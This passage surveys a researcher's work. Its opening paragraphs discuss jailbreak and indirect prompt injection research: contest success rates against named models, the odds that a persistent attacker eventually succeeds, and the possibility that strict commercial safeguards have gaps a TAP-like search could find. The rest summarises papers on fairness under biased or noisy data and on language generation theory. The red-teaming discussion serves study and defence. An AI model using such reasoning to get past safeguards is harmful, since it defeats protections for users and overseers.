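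A persistent attacker can also succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to work. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and capability was only weakly related to robustness. At a rate of 0.5%, someone who made 340 independent attempts, TAP's limit on GPT-4, would have about an 82% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since some scenarios are much harder than others, but successes in the contest kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

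Franco did not model the output filters and monitoring that companies often add to commercial products, and expects them to lower the success rates further. Such safeguards can be strict enough to stop legitimate research. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of whether models can break cryptographic systems, reports that safeguards prevented researchers from evaluating GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5. Even safeguards this strict may have gaps that a search like TAP could find, and testing for them would mean repeating the Llama Guard experiment on these newer safeguards.

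## Mehrotra's research on fairness and on language generation

Mehrotra wrote most of the fairness papers with L. Elisa Celis and Nisheeth Vishnoi, Yale researchers who did not work on TAP. The TAP paper mentions fairness only to suggest testing whether similar attacks can make models give biased answers. The fairness papers are about a different failure, in which a selection procedure follows its rules exactly but chooses the wrong people because its scores or records are wrong.

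### Quotas as a correction for biased scores

While Mehrotra was still at IIT Kanpur, he and his coauthors studied rankings made by someone who underrates one group, in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020). They used a model that Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan introduced in 2018. Each candidate has a latent utility, meaning their true value to the employer. A recruiter sees this value correctly for group A but sees only β times it for group B, where β is between 0 and 1.

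Suppose β is 0.7 and the recruiter has to choose four of these six candidates:

| Group | Latent utility | What the recruiter sees |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 80, 60 | 90, 80, 60 |
| B | 85, 75, 50 | 59.5, 52.5, 35 |

Going by the observed values, the recruiter takes everyone from A and only the best candidate from B, for a total latent utility of 315. If a rule requires at least two people from B, the recruiter must replace the A candidate with a utility of 60 with the B candidate with a utility of 75. The total rises to 330, the maximum for any four candidates. The rule works without anyone knowing β because it only sets how many people come from B, and the recruiter's own scores still determine which ones.

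In a ranking, the equivalent rule sets a minimum number from B in the top k places, for every k. Celis and colleagues proved that for any set of latent utilities, there are minimums that lead even a biased recruiter to the best possible ranking. But in general, working out those minimums requires knowing the latent utilities, which would make the rule unnecessary.

Their more practical theorem assumes two separate groups, each at least as large as the number of places, n. It also assumes that everyone's latent utility is an independent draw from the same uniform distribution, and that the weight given to each place falls gradually down the ranking. Under these assumptions, requiring B's share of every top k to match its share of the pool is enough to bring the expected total within a factor of 1 − O(n^(−ε/2) + n^(−1)) of the optimum, where ε is larger if the weights fall more gradually. The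 gap shrinks as n grows, and the same rule works for every β.

Suppose there are 500 candidates in each group, with latent utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 100 places of equal weight. If β is 0.7, nobody in B appears to be worth more than 0.7, so the recruiter fills every place from A, and the average latent utility of those selected is about 0.90. The proportional rule raises this average to about 0.95.

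The rule can do harm if the groups differ in latent utility. If B's true values in the first example were 50, 45 and 40, requiring two people from B would lower the total from 280 to 265. For the rule to help, the recruiter also has to rank people correctly within each group. With the original values, a recruiter who ranked the person with a value of 50 above the person with a value of 75 would get a total of 305 under the rule and 315 without it.

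Celis and colleagues tested the rule on the scores of 384,977 people who sat the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology in 2009. They treated the scores as latent utilities and simulated a recruiter who marked women down. With a well-chosen minimum, the ranking was close to the best possible. They got similar results with citation counts, which have no upper limit and so fall outside the theorem. Because the bias was simulated, these tests show how well the rule works if the model is right, but not whether real recruiters behave like the model.

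In another simulation, the researchers assumed that the exam itself understated women's ability, and scaled up women's scores until their average matched men's. Setting a minimum share of women among admitted students then raised the average latent utility if the minimum was between 11% and 19.4%, and 15% was best. Women were about a quarter of the candidates, so a minimum equal to their share would have been too high. A likely reason is that men's scores were more spread out, which put more men at the very top even after the averages matched. The paper's own data therefore did not meet the theorem's assumption of identical distributions.

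### When biases compound

In *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022) assumed that biases multiply for people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. If a recruiter sees women at 0.9 of their true value and Black candidates at 0.8, the recruiter sees Black women at 0.72. As evidence that biases compound, the paper cites a study of Swedish fellowship applications, in which women with no connection to the committee got lower scores than women with a connection or unconnected men.

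A quota for women and a separate quota for Black candidates do not control how many Black women the recruiter chooses. Suppose 400 candidates compete for 200 places, with 100 candidates in each combination of race and gender and the same even spread of latent utility in each. The best selection takes the top 50 from each combination. Proportional quotas require 100 women and 100 Black candidates. An extremely biased recruiter can meet them by taking nearly all the non-Black men and nearly all the Black women, since each Black woman counts towards both quotas. This selection leaves out even the best non-Black women and Black men, and has only two thirds of the attainable latent utility.

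Quotas of about 67 work better here, but even they recover only eight ninths. Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi proved that when these four combinations are equal in size and half the candidates are chosen, no pair of separate quotas can do better than about eight ninths as the bias becomes extreme. Applying their model to a large pool with these proportions gives the following shares of the attainable latent utility:

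| Bias against each group | No quotas | Best separate quotas | Quota for each combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 92% | 99.7% | Nearly 100% |
| β close to 0 | 83% | 89% | Nearly 100% |

So separate quotas recover almost everything unless the bias is very severe. By the paper's general theorem, they always fall short in large pools when both biases are present and no combination is too rare, but the guaranteed shortfall is small. For the proportions above, the share recovered is at most 1 − [(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)/24]², where β₁ and β₂ are the two biases. If both are 0.5, the guaranteed loss is only about 0.01%.

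Intersectional quotas set a minimum for each combination of traits, roughly in proportion to its size. As the pool grows, the share of latent utility they recover approaches 100%, for any strength of bias and any continuous distribution of that utility. The person setting them only needs to know the size of each combination. However, the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no trait, so ten traits produce 1,024, many of which will be tiny or empty in a real pool.

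The case for intersectional quotas also depends on how the biases combine. If being Black lowers a candidate's score by 10 points, being a woman lowers it by 20 and being both lowers it by exactly 30, suitable separate quotas are enough. The paper is theoretical and has no data on whether biases usually add up this way. Its authors acknowledge that it may be unrealistic to assume independent draws of latent utility, and that they left out how people might change their behaviour in response to quotas.

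### When the records of group membership are wrong

All these quotas require knowing who belongs to which group. Records of protected attributes such as race and gender are often wrong or missing, and some organisations fill the gaps by guessing. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, has estimated people's race from their surname and location.

Mehrotra and Celis (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, pointed out that a quota based on faulty records can make a selection less fair than no quota would. Suppose half of a large pool is white, latent utility is similar in both groups, and the records wrongly list a fifth of the non-white candidates as white. Choosing the best 100 people would give about 50 from each group. Choosing the best 50 from each recorded group would give about 58 non-white candidates and 42 white ones, because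 some of the places for white candidates would go to non-white candidates.

Their method instead uses the probability that each person belongs to each group, so someone with a 70% chance counts as 0.7 of a member. Among selections whose expected group counts are close to the quotas, it looks for the one with the highest total utility. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out in a large selection, so the true counts are usually close to the expected ones.

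The formal guarantee is loose. With p groups, n places and a tolerance δ, the method breaks each quota by at most p + 2δn places, with probability at least 1 − 4p·exp(−δ²n/3). For two groups, 1,000 places and a tolerance of 0.1, this guarantees at least a 71% chance of breaking each quota by no more than 202 places. The method did better in the paper's simulations, producing fairer selections than the methods that ignored the errors.

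Ranking is harder because a ranking should be fair at every length, and errors have little chance to cancel out near the top. If each candidate is equally likely to belong to either of two groups, the top two places go to the same group half the time. In *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022) therefore allowed more leeway near the top, raising the limit on each group by a fraction of about 1/√k for the top k places. Ignoring constants, if the target is an equal split, this allows up to 55 people from one group in the top 100 and 3 in the top 4. They proved that no method can do much better. In their experiments, their method's fairest rankings scored 2–10% higher on fairness than the fairest from earlier methods.

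### An adversary who changes the records

Errors chosen by an adversary do not cancel out. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) studied this problem in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* for classifiers, which make yes-or-no predictions such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Their adversary sees all the training data, knows how the learning algorithm works and has unlimited computing power. It can pick any fraction η of the training records and, in the basic version, change only the protected attribute in each.

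One fairness measure in the paper is the statistical rate, the lowest share of "yes" predictions in any group divided by the highest. A rate of 1 means every group gets "yes" equally often. This measure is easy to manipulate when a group is small. Suppose a classifier says yes to 490 of 980 people in one group and 5 of 20 in another, for a rate of 0.5. An adversary can raise the apparent rate to 0.99 by moving 10 of the rejected people from the small group to the large one, which changes only 1% of the records. If the smaller group had 200 people and the classifier said yes to 50 of them, the same change would raise the apparent rate from 0.5 to only about 0.53.

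The method therefore looks for the most accurate classifier that meets two conditions on the altered data. Its fairness must be close to the target τ, and every group must have enough "yes" predictions that the adversary cannot distort the rate too much. The number required depends on a parameter λ, which the user must know or estimate. Under the best fair classifier, the members of each group who get a "yes" must make up at least a fraction λ of the whole population.

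With enough data, the resulting classifier's error rate is at most about 2η above that of the best fair classifier, and its fairness is at most about 8ητ/(λ − 2η) below the target. If λ is 0.1, the target is 0.8 and the adversary changes 0.1% of the records, the fairness is at least about 0.73. If the adversary changes 1%, the fairness could be as much as 0.8 below the target, so no fairness above zero is guaranteed.

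Celis and colleagues also proved that much of this weakness is unavoidable. Without a lower limit such as λ, no algorithm can guarantee both useful accuracy and useful fairness. Even with such a limit, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate less than η above the best, and any that guarantees a much smaller fairness shortfall must be less accurate. More data does not help, because the adversary can alter the same fraction of a larger dataset. By contrast, when errors are random and independent, a larger selection brings the true numbers closer to the target.

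The researchers compared their method with an older one designed for random errors, using 1,000 synthetic records and a target statistical rate of 0.8. When an adversary changed 5% of the records, the older method's accuracy fell to 80%, while the new method's stayed at 99.9%. Both had a rate of about 0.8. But a classifier trained with no fairness rule also had near-perfect accuracy and a rate of 0.8, so this test mainly shows that correcting for the wrong kind of error can reduce accuracy.

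The test on COMPAS, a set of 6,172 records about criminal defendants, is more informative because the ordinary classifier was less fair than the target of 0.9. Two adversaries each changed the recorded gender in 3.5% of the training data. Against the first adversary, the new method raised the statistical rate from 0.80 to 0.92, but accuracy fell from 67% to 60%. An earlier method reached 0.87 with 65% accuracy. Against the second, the new method reached 0.91 with 61% accuracy, and another earlier method reached 0.97 with 57% accuracy.

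These results are far better than the basic guarantee requires. With 3.5% of the records altered, the guarantee would allow the rate to fall to about 0.31 even if λ were 0.5, the highest possible value for two groups. But the researchers did not design the two adversaries to be as harmful as possible, so a different adversary might do more damage.

### False output and coverage in language generation

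Mehrotra's later work on language generation is more abstract. It treats a language as an infinite set of strings and counts anything outside the set as false. An algorithm is given a possibly infinite list of candidate languages and examples from one of them, without being told which one. It must then produce new strings from that language.

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that for any such list, an algorithm can eventually stop producing false strings. But their algorithm did this by covering less and less of the language, a problem known as mode collapse. They asked whether an algorithm could avoid false output and still cover the whole language.

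Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, which appeared at the theory conference STOC in 2025, proved that for most lists of candidate languages, no algorithm can learn from examples to cover the whole language without producing false outputs. Suppose the language is either all the positive whole numbers or all of them except one. If the number 7 has not come up, it may be the exception, or it may just not have appeared yet. An algorithm risks a false output if it produces 7 and risks missing part of the language if it never does. More examples may show that 7 belongs to the language, but there will always be other numbers that have not appeared.

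The proof relies on classic results by E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin, who showed that for most lists no algorithm can reliably identify the language from examples. If a generator produced every valid string and no invalid ones, someone could identify the language by checking which strings the generator can produce. Since identification is impossible for these lists, no such generator can exist for them. The argument requires that this check be possible, which it is for any system that writes one token at a time, including today's language models. Kalavasis and colleagues report that later work, some of it their own, removed this condition.

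If the training data also include negative examples, which are strings labelled as false, an algorithm can learn to cover the whole language without false output, for any list of candidates. In the example above, a single label marking 7 as false would be enough. The authors take this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback, which shows a model what not to say. Real feedback is much weaker than the theory's negative examples, though, because it covers few of the possible errors and is sometimes wrong.

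The impossibility result also uses a strict standard. A generator fails if it can produce even one false string, however unlikely, or if there is a valid string it can never produce. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how often a language model must make things up, and it is compatible with a model that is almost always right and covers almost everything. In *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (May 2026), Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, including Mehrotra, showed that even an algorithm with no memory of earlier examples can eventually avoid false output if no example repeats forever. They also showed that limited memory weakens the guarantees on how much of the language the algorithm covers.
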